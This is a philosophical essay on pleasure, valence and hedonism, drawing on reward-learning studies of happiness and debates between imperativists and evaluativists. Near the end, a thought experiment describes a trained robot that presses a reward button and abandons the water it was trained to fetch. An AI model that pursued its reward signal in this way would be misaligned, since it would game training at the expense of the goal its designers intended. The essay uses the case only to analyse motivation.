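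Suppose *w*₂ is 4 and *w*₃ is 6, and a woman takes a gamble with equal chances of £2 and nothing, so *E* is £1. If she wins, her happiness rises by 4 + 6 = 10 points, and if she loses, it changes by 4 − 6 = −2. If the worse outcome were £1 instead of nothing, *E* would be £1.50, and winning the same £2 would add only 6 + 3 = 9 points, because she expected more.

On average, the equation explained 47 percent of the variation in each person's ratings. All three weights were positive, and the weight on errors was larger than the weight on expectations. The pattern held in two more laboratory groups. In one, 22 people could see their total earnings throughout, which makes it less likely that the ratings were just guesses about how much money they had. In the other, the researchers hid about half of the gambles' outcomes from 21 people, and a good prospect raised happiness even when the player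 never learned the result.

The researchers then put a shorter version of the game on smartphones, and 18,420 people played it for points. The three weights were again positive, with errors counting for more than expectations. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues later ran a preregistered replication (*Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, 2021). FORRT's replication atlas records it as successful, with the original results "mostly confirmed".

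Rutledge and colleagues concluded that happiness depends on whether things are going better than expected, not on how well they are going. This goes a little beyond their equation, in which a guaranteed sum and a good prospect also make people happier. A temporal-difference theorist could reply that a good offer is itself a pleasant surprise. But if happiness were just the sum of such surprises, each fading over time, expectations should affect it about as much as prediction errors do, and they affected it less.

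In the scans, activity in the ventral striatum, which receives signals from dopamine neurons, predicted how happy people would later say they were. While people were considering how happy they were, their ratings correlated instead with activity in the right anterior insula, a region involved in awareness of the body.

A later experiment, reported in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), separated what people won from what they could learn. In it, 75 people bet on races between two cars. The screen showed the prize for each car, which was random and unrelated to its chance of winning. Players had to work out the chances from earlier races, so they could learn something useful from a win or a loss but not from the size of a prize.

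Players considered both the prizes and the chances of winning when choosing a car. Their happiness, however, depended on how surprising it was that their car had won or lost, and surprise about the amount of money added little. This fits the idea that affect serves learning. It is also a problem for a simple form of hedonism, because players who wanted only to feel happy in the next few seconds would have had little reason to prefer the bigger prize. A hedonist can answer that the players wrongly expected the bigger prize to please them, or that they were looking forward to a good final score.

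But happiness did not simply reflect the learning process. In one version of the game, the better car changed every 20 races. Players responded by learning about three times as fast from each result, so older races had less influence on their choices but affected their happiness just as much as before.

### Mood and momentum

In *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) extended this account to mood. They proposed that mood is roughly a running average of recent surprises, so a good mood means things have lately gone better than expected. They also suggested a possible function for this average.

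Suppose an animal has learned how much fruit to expect from each tree, and after a wet spring every tree has more than usual. If the animal learned about each tree separately, it would have to discover the increase one tree at a time. But a few pleasant surprises put it in a good mood, which makes the next fruit seem better than it is. The animal therefore raises its expectations to match the new supply sooner. Similarly, a bad mood helps it lower its expectations sooner as fruit becomes scarce before winter.

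In an experiment on how mood affects learning, people played two sets of slot machines that paid out at similar rates. Between the two sets, they won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune. Among people who described themselves as emotionally unstable, those who had won on the wheel later preferred the second set, which they had played in a better mood, while those who had lost preferred the first.

The same mechanism could go wrong. If a low mood makes outcomes seem worse, those outcomes cause more disappointment, which lowers mood further. Eldar and colleagues suggest that this loop may contribute to depression. They also describe how someone who learns too slowly from bad news could be unhappy, because her expectations stay too high and she keeps being disappointed.

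Most of this evidence comes from laboratory games, but Eldar, Roth and colleagues (2018), in *Decodability of Reward Learning Signals Predicts Mood Fluctuations*, used wearable sensors to study people in daily life. They could predict later changes in a person's mood from how well they could detect that person's response to reward in the recordings.

### Byrnes's account of what pleasure trains

Byrnes has since worked out in more detail how pleasure could train the rest of the mind. His account is the clearest version of the signal view in terms of subsystems, but his terms differ from those used here. His "hedonic tone" is pleasantness or unpleasantness, which is valence as defined here. He uses "valence" for a signal that determines whether a person's current thought persists. That signal is closer to wanting, and "pull" is a better name for it here.

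On his account, a person constantly has thoughts such as "I could open the window". If the thought's pull is positive, it stays in mind and may lead her to get up. If the pull is negative, the thought disappears and another one replaces it. The pull has two sources:

- Innate circuits, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, produce a pleasure signal. They respond to things like water on the tongue of a thirsty person.
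- A learned value estimate responds to the content of the thought. It reflects how similar thoughts have turned out in the past.

The pull is a weighted average of the pleasure signal and the learned estimate, and the weights change with the situation. The pleasure signal dominates when the walker is drinking, because her innate circuits then get good evidence about how things are going. They get little evidence when she is working on a maths problem, so the learned estimate dominates.

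The pull also trains the estimate, so while she drinks, the estimated value of thoughts about drinking moves toward the pleasure signal. Without that signal, each thought's value moves toward the value of the next thought, as in the temporal-difference rule. The next time she is out walking, the thought of turning toward a spring resembles the thoughts she had while drinking from one, so it has a positive pull before she has tasted anything.

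This explains how someone can willingly do something unpleasant. Suppose the walker has a blister and each step produces a pleasure signal of −2, but the learned value of "I'm walking to the spring" is +6. If the pleasure signal has a weight of 0.3 and the learned value has a weight of 0.7, the pull is 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 × 6 = 3.6, and she keeps walking. Byrnes gives the example of someone who goes upstairs in the cold to get a sweater, which is unpleasant, but she does it because she is thinking about getting the sweater.

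Shenhav would say the walker keeps going because she expects to feel better. On Byrnes's account, she doesn't need to predict a feeling, because the learned estimate can favour the thought of water directly. He agrees that people also anticipate feelings. For example, a man imagining an insult may think he would be furious, while feeling only slightly annoyed as he imagines it.

Byrnes thinks it should sound almost tautological that people do things when the thought of doing them has a positive pull. Sidgwick pointed out a similar sense in which everyone does "as he pleases". That people act this way is no evidence for hedonism, because a thought can have a positive pull when the person neither feels pleasure nor is thinking of any.

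A common objection is that innate circuits could not produce the pleasure of an email from an old friend, since the genome contains no information about friends or emails. Byrnes answers that these circuits also receive input from parts of the brain that learn during life. Those parts could learn to recognise, for instance, when someone likes us, and the innate circuits could respond to that. But he says he does not yet know how most social instincts work. When he first set out his account of pleasure, he thought there was about a 30 percent chance that he would soon find it importantly wrong. Research on learning supports many parts of the account, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

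### Why the signal might adapt and compare

Good fortune makes people happy for only a short time, which may seem odd if pleasure evolved to teach animals what is good for them. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, argue that we should expect this if happiness is a good tool for measuring and ranking actions. Collins, in *The evolution of happiness*, explains that their argument starts from limits on how much happiness a person can feel.

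Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 10 and a person cannot notice differences smaller than 1. If the scale had to cover every possible meal from 0 to 1,000 calories, one point would stand for 100 calories, and she could not tell a meal of 420 calories from one of 480. But if all the meals available to her have between 400 and 500 calories, a scale covering only that range would be better. One point would then stand for 10 calories, and the 480-calorie meal would feel six points better than the 420-calorie one.

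The drawback is that the scale has to move when her circumstances improve. If she later has meals of 800 to 900 calories to choose from, an 850-calorie meal will feel only as good as a 450-calorie meal used to. In Rayo and Becker's model, the reference point shifts in this way, and happiness keeps returning to its long-term average. People compare themselves with others for a similar reason, since what others achieve is evidence of what is possible. An employer uses the same principle when it pays a bonus for beating the market average rather than for total sales.

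Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested a related idea with simulated learners. They distinguished the objective reward, which measures success at the task, from the subjective reward that the learner actually learns from. The subjective reward was a weighted sum:

subjective reward = *w*₁*r* + *w*₂(*r* − *Q*) + *w*₃(*r* − ρ)

Here *r* is the objective reward, *Q* is the value the learner expected from the action, and ρ is a level it aspires to. The researchers searched for the weights that maximized objective reward over a learner's lifetime. In many environments, learners that used expectations and comparisons learned faster and collected more objective reward than learners that used *r* alone.

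Comparison helped because it encouraged exploration. Suppose an action earns 2 and the learner aspires to 5. The comparison term is −3, so the learner soon values that action below untried ones, which it still values at zero. It then tries something else and may find a better option. But if its aspirations were far too high, or if there were many similar options, the learner was constantly dissatisfied and did worse.

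The successful learners were also less "happy", but only because Dubey and colleagues assumed that happiness is the subjective reward. Their simulations and Rayo and Becker's model show why a signal that adapts and compares would be useful, but not that human pleasure evolved for this reason. The argument is more convincing for satisfaction with income than for pain, since a broken leg needs protection until it heals.

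### Berg's claim that valence is prediction error

All these accounts allow that pleasure might accompany a learning signal or help to produce one. Berg (2026), in *Why Learning Requires Feeling*, makes the stronger claim that pleasure and displeasure are the learning signal. On his view, valence "just is" goal-relative prediction error, as heat is the motion of molecules, and an agent feels as pleasure or displeasure the same process that an observer would describe as error correction.

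Berg first argues that a learner needs to know both how large an error is and which way to correct it. The error therefore needs a sign, and he thinks a signed evaluation without feeling makes no sense. In his view, describing a system that registers an outcome as bad and learns to avoid it is already describing a system that feels bad.

This argument confuses two kinds of sign. Berg's main example is the training of neural networks, where a program calculates whether to raise or lower each weight. Correcting a single mistake usually requires raising some weights and lowering others, so these signs do not mean good or bad. The prediction error in the temporal-difference rule is a better candidate, since it is positive when things go better than expected. But we can describe it without saying that anything is "bad" for the learner, because a negative error just lowers a stored number, as it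 would in a spreadsheet that calculated the walker's table.

Berg says that a thermostat feels nothing, because it compares the temperature with a target but never learns. He accepts that a simple program that learns from reward would have a minimal form of experience. But the thermostat's comparison also has a positive or negative sign, so the sign alone cannot be what makes feeling necessary. Berg needs a separate reason to think that using the sign for learning adds a feeling.

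His second argument is that if two things have the same structure and effects, and no evidence distinguishes them, the best explanation is that they are one thing. As evidence, he cites cases in which feelings change with the body's needs or a person's expectations. In a study by Ulrike Bingel and colleagues, people received the same dose of a painkiller for the same painful heat. The drug gave twice as much relief when they expected it to work, and none when they expected it not to.

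These cases show that evaluation affects feeling, as every account in this section predicts, but not that the two are identical. Rutledge and colleagues' equation, which Berg also cites, fits identity less well, since happiness depended partly on good prospects and on events from several trials earlier. Berg might say that the equation describes mood and that only momentary feelings are prediction errors, but that would leave mood unexplained. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* adds that in studies of perception, people tend to feel better when their predictions succeed. Berg could say that successful predictions meet a goal of understanding what one sees, but he would have to say when people have that goal.

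The most serious difficulty comes from one of Berg's own examples, in which an agent expects a large penalty and gets it. The agent's prediction error is close to zero, but Berg says the agent still feels bad because the penalty frustrates one of its goals. In the temporal-difference rule, if the agent expects −10 and gets −10, with nothing more to come, the prediction error is δ = −10 − (−10) = 0. So if the agent feels bad, that feeling is not the prediction error.

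Berg's phrase "goal-relative prediction error" therefore covers two quantities: how far an outcome differs from what the agent expected, and how far it falls short of the agent's goal. The second explains why an expected penalty hurts, but the first drives learning in the rule he cites, and the dopamine neurons seemed to track the first. He would have to choose between them or say how they combine. He also leaves open whether the pleasure of eating something involves comparison with a goal or is a more primitive reaction to the taste. If it is a reaction to the taste, at least one kind of valence is not goal-relative prediction error.

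If Berg is right, training an AI system already gives it experiences. He suspects that these are mostly unpleasant, because training works by reducing a measure of error called the loss. But a programmer could subtract a constant large enough to make the loss always negative, and the system would learn in exactly the same way. Whether training is mostly pleasant or unpleasant cannot depend on the choice of that constant.

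Berg proposes a test that could count against his identity claim. He predicts that if researchers found the parts of an AI system that compute goal-relative error and reversed their sign, the system would start to learn the wrong things and would also report pleasure where it had reported displeasure. If only one of these changes occurred, that would be evidence against the claim. If both occurred, that would be weaker evidence for it, because a system trained on human writing may have learned to describe success as pleasant whether or not it feels anything.

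## Whether pleasure represents value or commands more of itself

A signal can be about something, as the reading on a fuel gauge is about the fuel in the tank. Philosophers disagree about whether pleasure is about things like water and food, or about the pleasant experience itself. Moore thought the pleasant feeling he got from the idea of a glass of port could make him want the port rather than the pleasure. Whether he was right depends partly on what that feeling is about.

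### How the answer bears on hedonism

Suppose that valence drives every choice, as Shenhav thinks it drives all motivated behaviour. The thirsty walker pictures the spring, feels a small lift and turns toward it. We could then argue for hedonism in three steps:

1. Whenever people choose, they take the option that feels best when they imagine it.
2. The pleasantness of an experience is a command to get more of that experience, and unpleasantness is a command to get less of it.
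3. So every choice aims at getting or avoiding some experience of the chooser's own.

If the walker's lift instead represents the water as good, the third step does not follow, because her choice aims at the water. Carruthers says that if the argument succeeds, we may have to rethink what moral agents are and even whether people have virtues of character.

Philosophers call the command view imperativism and the value view evaluativism. But a command could also concern the water, and a representation of value could also concern the experience, so there are four possible views:

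| | About the world | About the experience |
|---|---|---|
| **Command** | "Get more of this water" | "Get more of this experience" |
| **Representation of value** | "This water is good" | "This experience is good" |

If valence drives every choice, both views in the right-hand column lead to hedonism and neither view in the left-hand column does. So whether pleasure is a command matters less for hedonism than whether it is about the world or the experience.

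### Reflexive imperativism

*More of me! Less of me!* (Barlassina and Khan Hayward, 2019) is the main defence of the view at the top right. They begin with the difference between "Ben is closing the door" and "Ben, close the door!" The first sentence describes something and can be true or false, while the second directs Ben to do something, which he either does or doesn't do. They think mental states differ in the same way. Calling a feeling a command means its function is to bring something about, not to describe how things are.

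This would explain why pleasure and pain motivate people directly, since commands by their nature direct action. Seeing a red apple makes someone reach for it only if she also wants an apple. A headache motivates her to get rid of it without any further desire, and "because it feels bad" fully explains why she wants it gone.

Suppose a man's hand is under scalding water. On one theory, his pain has two parts. One represents a burning disturbance in his hand, and the other is the command "Less of this experience!" The command is reflexive because the experience it refers to includes the command itself. A pleasant warmth in the neck has the same structure, with "more" in place of "less".

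Barlassina and Khan Hayward make the command reflexive because the alternatives seem to miss what people in pain want. Manolo Martínez holds that a toothache commands a person to deal with the tooth. But people take painkillers, which do nothing for the tooth. Martínez answers that once someone has booked a dentist for the morning, she can do nothing more to obey the command. The command is then like spam, and she may as well silence it. Barlassina and Khan Hayward reply that people want the pain to stop as soon as it starts, when they can still do plenty about its cause.

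Colin Klein proposed that the command is a separate mental state that targets the sensation. One objection is that a smoker can have a strong urge to feel smoke in her throat, feel it, and get no pleasure from it.

Their theory works best for moods. A person may wake up miserable without being miserable about anything. On this theory, her misery can consist only of the command "Less of me!" She wants to stop feeling this way but doesn't know what would help, so she may stay in bed all day.

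In *Loopy regulations* (2019), the same two philosophers explain how a command about an experience leads to ordinary actions. A man enjoys eating a brownie. The pleasure motivates him to get more of that experience, and his decision-making system works out that the best way is to take another bite, so he comes to want more brownie. He wants it as a means to a pleasant experience, which is how Sober's hedonist explains the desire for bread.

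Still, reflexive imperativists can reject hedonism, because they can deny that valence drives every choice. Barlassina holds in *Valence* that most motivations to act on the world do not depend on affect. For example, the motor commands his brain issued as he typed the essay did not depend on how he felt. Mild hunger that feels neither good nor bad can also make someone eat.

The argument also has a gap between its second and third steps. Barlassina and Khan Hayward allow that the command may be directed at a cognitive subsystem rather than the person. If so, a hedonist would still have to show that the person shares the subsystem's aim.

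### Valence as a sense of value

Carruthers compares valence with the sense of approximate number. Someone who glances at two flocks of birds can see that one is larger without counting them, and babies and many animals can make similar comparisons without a concept of number. He thinks that a ripe strawberry similarly tastes good to some degree, and that a person can experience it as better than a bland one without thinking "this is good". In his view, pleasure is therefore a graded, nonconceptual representation of value.

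Judging that something is bad is different from feeling displeasure at it. A trainee and an experienced doctor may both judge an injury to be bad, but only the trainee feels disgust. For Carruthers, the trainee's disgust includes a nonconceptual representation of badness that the experienced doctor no longer has.

The value in question is adaptive value, or how much something helps or harms an organism's chances of passing on its genes. Natural selection has fixed some of these values, such as the positive value, for humans, of being liked. Animals learn others. For example, someone who is sick the morning after eating chicken salad may find the thought of chicken revolting for weeks.

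On this account, valence motivates people indirectly, by influencing decisions, which produce intentions that lead to action. Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, object that representing coffee as good could not make anyone drink it without a further attitude in favour of good things. Carruthers can answer that the decision process already meets this need, since it selects whichever option the mind represents as best. Imperativists also need a decision process to turn "more of this" into another sip, so the objection doesn't favour either side much.

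### Whether valence needs to be a command

Carruthers's first argument against imperativism is that commands are unnecessary. According to the leading theories of mental content, a signal represents whatever it carries information about, if carrying that information explains its role in the mind. Valence guides choice and learning well because it tracks what is good and bad for the organism. So even an imperativist should accept that valence represents value.

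On Carruthers's account, when an apple tastes better than expected, the mind raises the value it stores for apples. An imperativist could say that eating the apple produced a stronger command than expected. Carruthers accepts that this is consistent with the evidence, but argues that the command adds nothing to the explanation.

Martínez and Barlassina reply that valence is probably a command, because it carries little information about the world and a lot about behaviour. On their test, a state is probably a description if it carries more information about the world than about what the organism will do next, and probably a command if the reverse is true. Seeing a tree leaves open what someone will do, but disgust at the smell of rotten fish makes it likely that she will move away.

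Their main evidence is a 1976 study by Mower of how pleasant people found different temperatures. A cool stimulus felt good to people whose bodies were too warm and bad to people whose bodies were too cold, and a warm stimulus had the opposite effect. So we can infer almost nothing about the temperature of the stimulus or of the person's body from pleasantness alone.

This reply overlooks what we can infer about the two temperatures together. Suppose the air is equally likely to be warm or cool, and a woman's body is equally likely to be too cold or too hot, whatever the air is like. The air feels pleasant only if it is warm when she is cold or cool when she is hot. Learning that it feels pleasant then gives us:

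- no information about the temperature of the air by itself
- no information about the temperature of her body by itself
- one bit of information about the combination, because it rules out two of the four equally likely cases

If she always stays in pleasant air and leaves unpleasant air, the feeling also carries one bit of information about her behaviour. By Martínez and Barlassina's own test, a state that is equally informative about the world and about behaviour has both kinds of content.

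They anticipate part of this answer and object that "warm air and a cold body, or cool air and a hot body" is a jumble of unrelated conditions, which minds do not normally represent. But in both conditions the air brings the body closer to its normal temperature, which is an important similarity. The model of thirst and hunger that Juechems and Summerfield used similarly measures value as movement toward what the body needs.

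Martínez and Barlassina have a better answer to Carruthers's observation that neuroscientists describe decisions in terms of value, not commands. In decision theory, "value" is a technical measure of what someone prefers. In their example, a hungry person gets 5 units of pleasantness from imagining an apple and 1 from imagining water, so she picks the apple. The model predicts the same choice whether these numbers stand for how good each option seems or for how strongly each imagined experience commands her to get more of it.

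Valence probably carries information about value, as Carruthers argues, but it might also be a command. Ruth Millikan coined the term "pushmi-pullyu" for representations that both describe and direct. If valence is one of these, whether hedonism is true still depends on whether valence directs people toward the world or toward their own experience.

### Brain regions and horrible sights

Carruthers's second argument is about where valence is found in the brain. "More of this!" amounts to an instruction to do something, so he would expect to find it near the areas that plan movements or keep goals active, in the upper and outer parts of the frontal lobes. Neuroscientists instead find positive valence mostly in circuits that connect the ventral striatum with the orbitofrontal cortex, and negative valence mostly in circuits that connect the amygdala, the anterior insula and other parts of the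 orbitofrontal cortex.

Martínez and Barlassina answer that the command "more of this" doesn't specify a movement or a plan for getting more, and that a person can receive it without intending to obey. A marathon runner's pain commands less of itself, but she still intends to finish. We should therefore not expect to find the command in brain areas that handle movements and intentions.

This seems right, and it leaves the anatomical argument weak. The anatomy doesn't support imperativism either. Martínez and Barlassina argue that valence arises late in processing, after the brain has combined information about the world with information about the body, and that late states tend to be commands. But a representation of how good the air is for a cold person would also have to arise at that stage. They also regard a state's position and the information it carries as fallible guides to its content.

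Carruthers's third argument is about attention. A proofreader who comes across the word "island" may suddenly start daydreaming about a holiday in the Caribbean. Imperativists can say that the pleasant memory carries the command "more of me", which he can obey by attending to it. But gruesome accidents also hold people's attention, and people say they couldn't help looking. If the experience of seeing an accident carries the command "less of me", people should look away or never notice it. Carruthers's simpler explanation is that very bad things matter to an organism as much as very good ones, so both attract attention.

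Imperativists can say that other motives outweigh the command. Barlassina and Khan Hayward had already allowed that an unpleasant experience might not change what someone does, because of distraction or a stronger motive. Curiosity, for example, could keep a driver looking at a crash. People also cover their eyes during horror films, which suggests that some of them want both to look and to look away.

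But this defense explains attention to the accident differently from attention to the daydream. Imperativists would do better to say that strong valence of either kind attracts attention, whatever it commands. That would answer the objection from the accident, but they could then no longer use attention as evidence that valence is a command. This gives Carruthers a modest advantage.

### Moods, peppers and a stroke patient

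Misery about nothing in particular is harder for Carruthers to explain, since he thinks unpleasant feelings represent something as bad. Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, imagines a man who wakes up miserable although nothing in his life seems bad to him. Carruthers replies that depressed people do respond to the world. For example, a depressed person looks at azaleas in bloom and feels nothing. She knows they normally bring her joy, and her lack of joy then seems bad to her. Her listless body may seem bad too.

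This is a plausible description of many cases of depression, but a person might wake up miserable before she has noticed that anything fails to please her. The description also implies that some bad feelings are partly about a person's own lack of feeling. Carruthers can accept this without accepting hedonism, because a pluralist agrees that people sometimes want to feel better for its own sake.

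Both sides have used the case of a 57-year-old man who could no longer feel ordinary pain in his left hand after a stroke. When researchers stimulated the hand with a laser, he reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling that he wanted to avoid, but he could not say whether it was hot, cold or like a touch. Barlassina and Khan Hayward took this to be displeasure that was not about anything. Carruthers points out that, when quoting the researchers, they left out that the man located the feeling "somewhere between fingertip and shoulder", so he did seem to feel that something bad was happening in his arm.

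*Loopy regulations* raises another difficulty for evaluativists. A woman bites into a very hot pepper and gulps down milk, although she knows the pepper has not damaged her mouth. If the burning represented damage as bad, this knowledge should have stopped her from acting on the burning. An evaluativist can compare the burning to an optical illusion, since a straight stick in water keeps looking bent even to people who know it is straight. But those people don't act as if the stick were bent, whereas the woman drinks the milk.

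Carruthers could answer that beliefs affect intuitive choices partly by changing how things feel. Jumping from a plane may be terrifying or exhilarating, depending on whether the jumper believes she has a working parachute. Believing that a pepper is harmless does not ease the burning, so the burning continues to guide what the woman does. A simpler explanation is that she wants the burning to stop. A pluralist can agree about the pepper and still hold that a person who rescues a child wants the child to live.

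### Imagining a pizza

Barlassina also argues from how people imagine their options. Someone choosing between pizza and pasta imagines tasting each, and on his view it is these imagined experiences that feel good or bad. He cites evidence that such choices use brain areas involved in imagining experiences. Hungry people also make different choices about what to eat later, as we would expect if they use their present state to simulate a future one.

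This evidence shows how people imagine things, but not what they value. Carruthers agrees that people use sensory images when they choose, but says they evaluate what the images represent. Fear of a real bear is a response to the bear, not to the experience of seeing it, so fear of an imagined bear should be a response to the imagined bear.

Barlassina's view also has an odd consequence, which he discusses. If imagining the taste of pizza carries the command "more of this experience", a person could obey by continuing to imagine it. He replies that the person is trying to decide what to order, and that only ordering the pizza both satisfies the command and settles what to order. But then something other than the command has given the person the task of ordering food. If the pleasant image instead represents pizza as good, it is easier to see why the person wants a real one.

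Carruthers argued in 2018 that people who die for a revolution cannot be seeking an experience they will have afterwards. Barlassina answers that such people often identify with their group so strongly that they can imagine living on in it. He cites research on "identity fusion" among fighters and religious fundamentalists. This may explain some martyrs, but it is implausible for a woman who is glad, as she makes her will, that her daughter will keep the house. She can picture her daughter living there without imagining herself still around to enjoy it.

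Carruthers and Barlassina also disagree about evolution. Carruthers thinks natural selection would favour minds that evaluate what happens in the world, since an animal's feelings do not in themselves matter to its fitness. Barlassina answers that evolution builds on what already exists, and that a system for choosing between experiences was easy to add because humans could already imagine future ones. But in *Valence* he admits he is still puzzled about why people need feelings that command more or less of themselves, since other motives could have got them to act.

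### Hedonism in *Human Motives*

Carruthers's book *Human Motives* tries to refute the strongest form of hedonism that the science of affect would support. In *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"* (2024), a short summary of the book, he grants that people and other animals use pleasure and displeasure as a common currency. An animal deciding whether to raid a beehive, for example, weighs the pain of the stings against the pleasure of the honey. If so, someone who saves a life seems to act because she expects saving it to feel good, or not saving it to feel bad.

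Carruthers thinks this hedonism avoids all the earlier criticisms, partly because it does not require people to have beliefs about what will please them. The new hedonist can even accept Garson's decisive case, in which someone wants a thing but expects no pleasure from it, provided that imagining it feels good now. The hedonist can therefore explain why the woman makes her will without supposing that she expects any later pleasure.

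Carruthers avoids hedonism by treating pleasure as a representation of value. On his view, when a rescuer imagines saving a life, the pleasure she feels is her mind's representation of the rescue as good. She acts because saving the life seems to her worth doing in itself. Her choice involves pleasure, but pleasure isn't her goal, just as reaching for a cup involves seeing it, but the sight of the cup isn't the goal.

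Carruthers may concede too much when he accepts that hedonism would follow if pleasure were an intrinsically good property of experience. Such a pleasure could still cause a choice without being its aim, just as Moore thought that the pleasure of imagining a glass of port helped cause his desire but that what he desired was the port. Hedonism would follow only if people also chose an option because they were responding to the goodness of the feeling itself. Carruthers's evaluativism may therefore not be the only way to avoid hedonism.

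### Adaptive value and what people value

Carruthers identifies the value that pleasure represents with inclusive fitness, which covers an organism's own reproduction and its effects on its relatives' reproduction. Pleasure could never represent value correctly if value were not part of the natural world. Identifying value with fitness avoids this problem, because whether something promotes fitness is a biological fact.

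But hardly anyone wants inclusive fitness. Couples who use contraception enjoy sex without wanting more descendants. Someone who dives into a river to save a stranger may reduce her fitness, so on this account her feeling that the rescue is good could misrepresent its value. It would be strange to say she was mistaken because the stranger was unrelated to her.

In a 2025 post, Carruthers says that pleasure does not represent adaptive value "as such". Biologists would mention fitness to explain why the feeling exists and when it is accurate, but the person who has it does not think about fitness. The rescue just seems good to her. This distinction between the feeling's evolved function and her motive seems enough to show that she is not secretly trying to spread her genes.

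It does not show that she values the rescue for its own sake. Valence attaches to means as well as ends, so the sound of the spring feels good to the walker even though she cares about it only as a sign of water. Carruthers also thinks natural selection has made being admired pleasant. The rescue might therefore seem good to the woman only because she expects people to admire her for it.

By Garson's test, the woman's desire to save the stranger was instrumental if she would lose it once she believed that nobody would find out. But suppose she learned to enjoy helping because people praised her as a child, and now wants to help even when no praise will follow. Her desire came from praise but no longer depends on any belief about praise, so it is ultimate by Garson's definition. Carruthers's theory allows such desires, but to know how common they are, we need evidence about what people do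 when the praise or the relief disappears.

### Schroeder's alternative

Timothy Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), also held that pleasure represents a net increase in how well a person's desires are satisfied, compared with what she expected, and that displeasure represents a net decrease. To simplify, suppose a fan's desire for her team to win has a strength of 10, and she thinks they have an 80 percent chance. Her expected satisfaction is 8, so a win is worth 10 − 8 = +2 and a loss 0 − 8 = −8. She will be mildly pleased if they win and very unhappy if they lose.

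Carruthers explains desire in terms of pleasure, holding that to want something is to represent it with pleasure built in. Schroeder instead explained pleasure in terms of desire. He held that wanting something for its own sake consists in the mind treating it as a reward, in the sense that it drives a certain kind of learning. On his view, the fan wants the win before she feels anything about it, much as Butler thought, and her delight registers that things have gone better than she expected.

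Carruthers criticises theories on which a pleasure is an experience that a person wants to have or continue. He says people often enjoy finishing a tedious job but rarely want the finishing to go on or to start another such job. This is a good objection to those theories but not to Schroeder's, because someone who finishes her tax return wanted to finish it, and her pleasure can represent the satisfaction of that desire.

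Schroeder relied heavily on the neuroscience of reward. A review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praised his clear exposition of this science but called the book's major claims "often questionable". His theory of pleasure resembles the view that pleasure is a prediction error, so it has the same trouble explaining why a fully expected drink still tastes good.

Schroeder's theory also has trouble with pleasures that come before any obvious desire. A baby who tastes something sweet for the first time clearly likes it. Schroeder would have to say that she already wanted sweetness, as Duncker's hormist would. Carruthers can say that the taste represents the food as good, which makes her want more of it.

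## Whether a mind trained by a signal comes to pursue the signal

A signal can shape a mind's goals without becoming one of them. A teacher's praise may give a student a lasting interest in chemistry, but it may also leave her working for praise. Hedonists think people who learned from pleasure now pursue pleasure, while defenders of the signal view think these people mostly pursue the things pleasure led them to want.

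### Two learners

Imagine two robots on a dry plain. Each has a sensor that sends a reward of 10 whenever a litre of water enters its tank. The reward strengthens the settings that led the robot to the water, so after many trips both robots are good at finding it. Both also plan their trips by predicting where each route will lead, giving it a score, subtracting a point for every kilometre of travel, and taking the route with the highest total.

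The water-scorer gives a plan 10 points for each litre it expects to collect. The reward-scorer gives a plan one point for each unit of reward it expects to receive. A mixed robot would give 8 points for each expected litre, plus a fifth of a point for each unit of expected reward.

| Plan | Distance | Water | Reward | Water-scorer | Reward-scorer | Mixed robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the spring | 2 km | 1 litre | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
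| Go to the stream | 5 km | 1 litre | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Stay put | 0 km | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press the button | 1 km | 0 | 10 | −1 | 9 | 1 |
| Go to the well | 3 km | 1 litre | 0 | 7 | −3 | 5 |

At first the robots know only about the spring, the stream and staying put. All three robots go to the spring, so nobody watching could tell them apart. Their training could not favour one over another either, because rewards had come with every litre and at no other time.

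Then someone installs a button that triggers the reward directly. The reward-scorer heads for the button, while the other two still go to the spring. The water-scorer can predict that the button would give it a reward of 10, but that prediction adds nothing to the plan's score. The well provides water without reward, because its water is too pure for the sensor to detect. If the spring and the stream dried up, the water-scorer and the mixed robot would go to the well, while the reward-scorer would press the button. If there were no water left anywhere, the mixed robot would press the button too. Motivational pluralists think people are something like the mixed robot.

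The robots' first choice after learning about the button and the well is the most informative, because further training may change later choices. If the water-scorer keeps going to the well without reward, training may weaken the settings that send it there, and it may eventually stop. Garson's reinforcement hedonism similarly predicts that a person could want water for its own sake today and still lose the desire later because drinking had stopped being pleasant.

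### Parents who care and parents who want to feel good

Sober and Wilson argued in *Unto Others* that natural selection would have favoured something like the water-scorer or the mixed robot, at least in parents. Human children need years of help, so parents must have a dependable desire to give it. Natural selection could have made parents care about their children's welfare as an end. It could instead have made them care only about their own pleasure and pain, but feel good when their children did well and bad when they did badly. Or it could have given them both kinds of motive.

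Sober and Wilson thought that the mutations needed for each design were about equally likely to have been available, and that each design would use about the same amount of energy. As Garson explains, representing the thought "you eat ice cream" should take no more calories than representing "I eat ice cream". But Sober and Wilson thought parents who cared about their children directly would be more reliable.

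In *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (2006) examined four arguments they gave for this. He also described two ways a hedonistic parent might be motivated to help her child. She might expect to feel bad later if she doesn't help. Or she might feel bad now because her child needs help, and believe that helping will stop the feeling.

The first argument is that the link between belief and feeling will sometimes fail, so a parent may know her child is ill but feel no distress. Stich replies that natural selection often relies on imperfect links like this. It could have given people an ultimate desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger, but it gave them fear instead. The argument also doesn't apply to a parent who acts to avoid feeling bad later, because she doesn't need to feel distress now.

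Sober and Wilson also pointed out that a parent's pleasure at seeing her child thrive must exceed the pleasure of chocolate ice cream or a massage, and that arranging this may take some "tricky engineering". Stich answers that fear needs the same engineering, since a tiger on the path has to frighten a person more than the thought of stubbing her toe as she runs away. Edouard Machery added that altruistic parents need it too, because their desire to help their children has to outweigh their other ultimate desires most of the time.

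Their third argument is that natural selection would favour parents with both kinds of motive, because two mechanisms are more reliable than one. If each would get a parent to help 90 percent of the time, and they failed independently, at least one would work 99 percent of the time. Stich objects that backups have drawbacks and that natural selection often doesn't produce them. People have only one heart, for example. The two mechanisms also wouldn't be fully independent, since both depend on the parent noticing that her child needs help.

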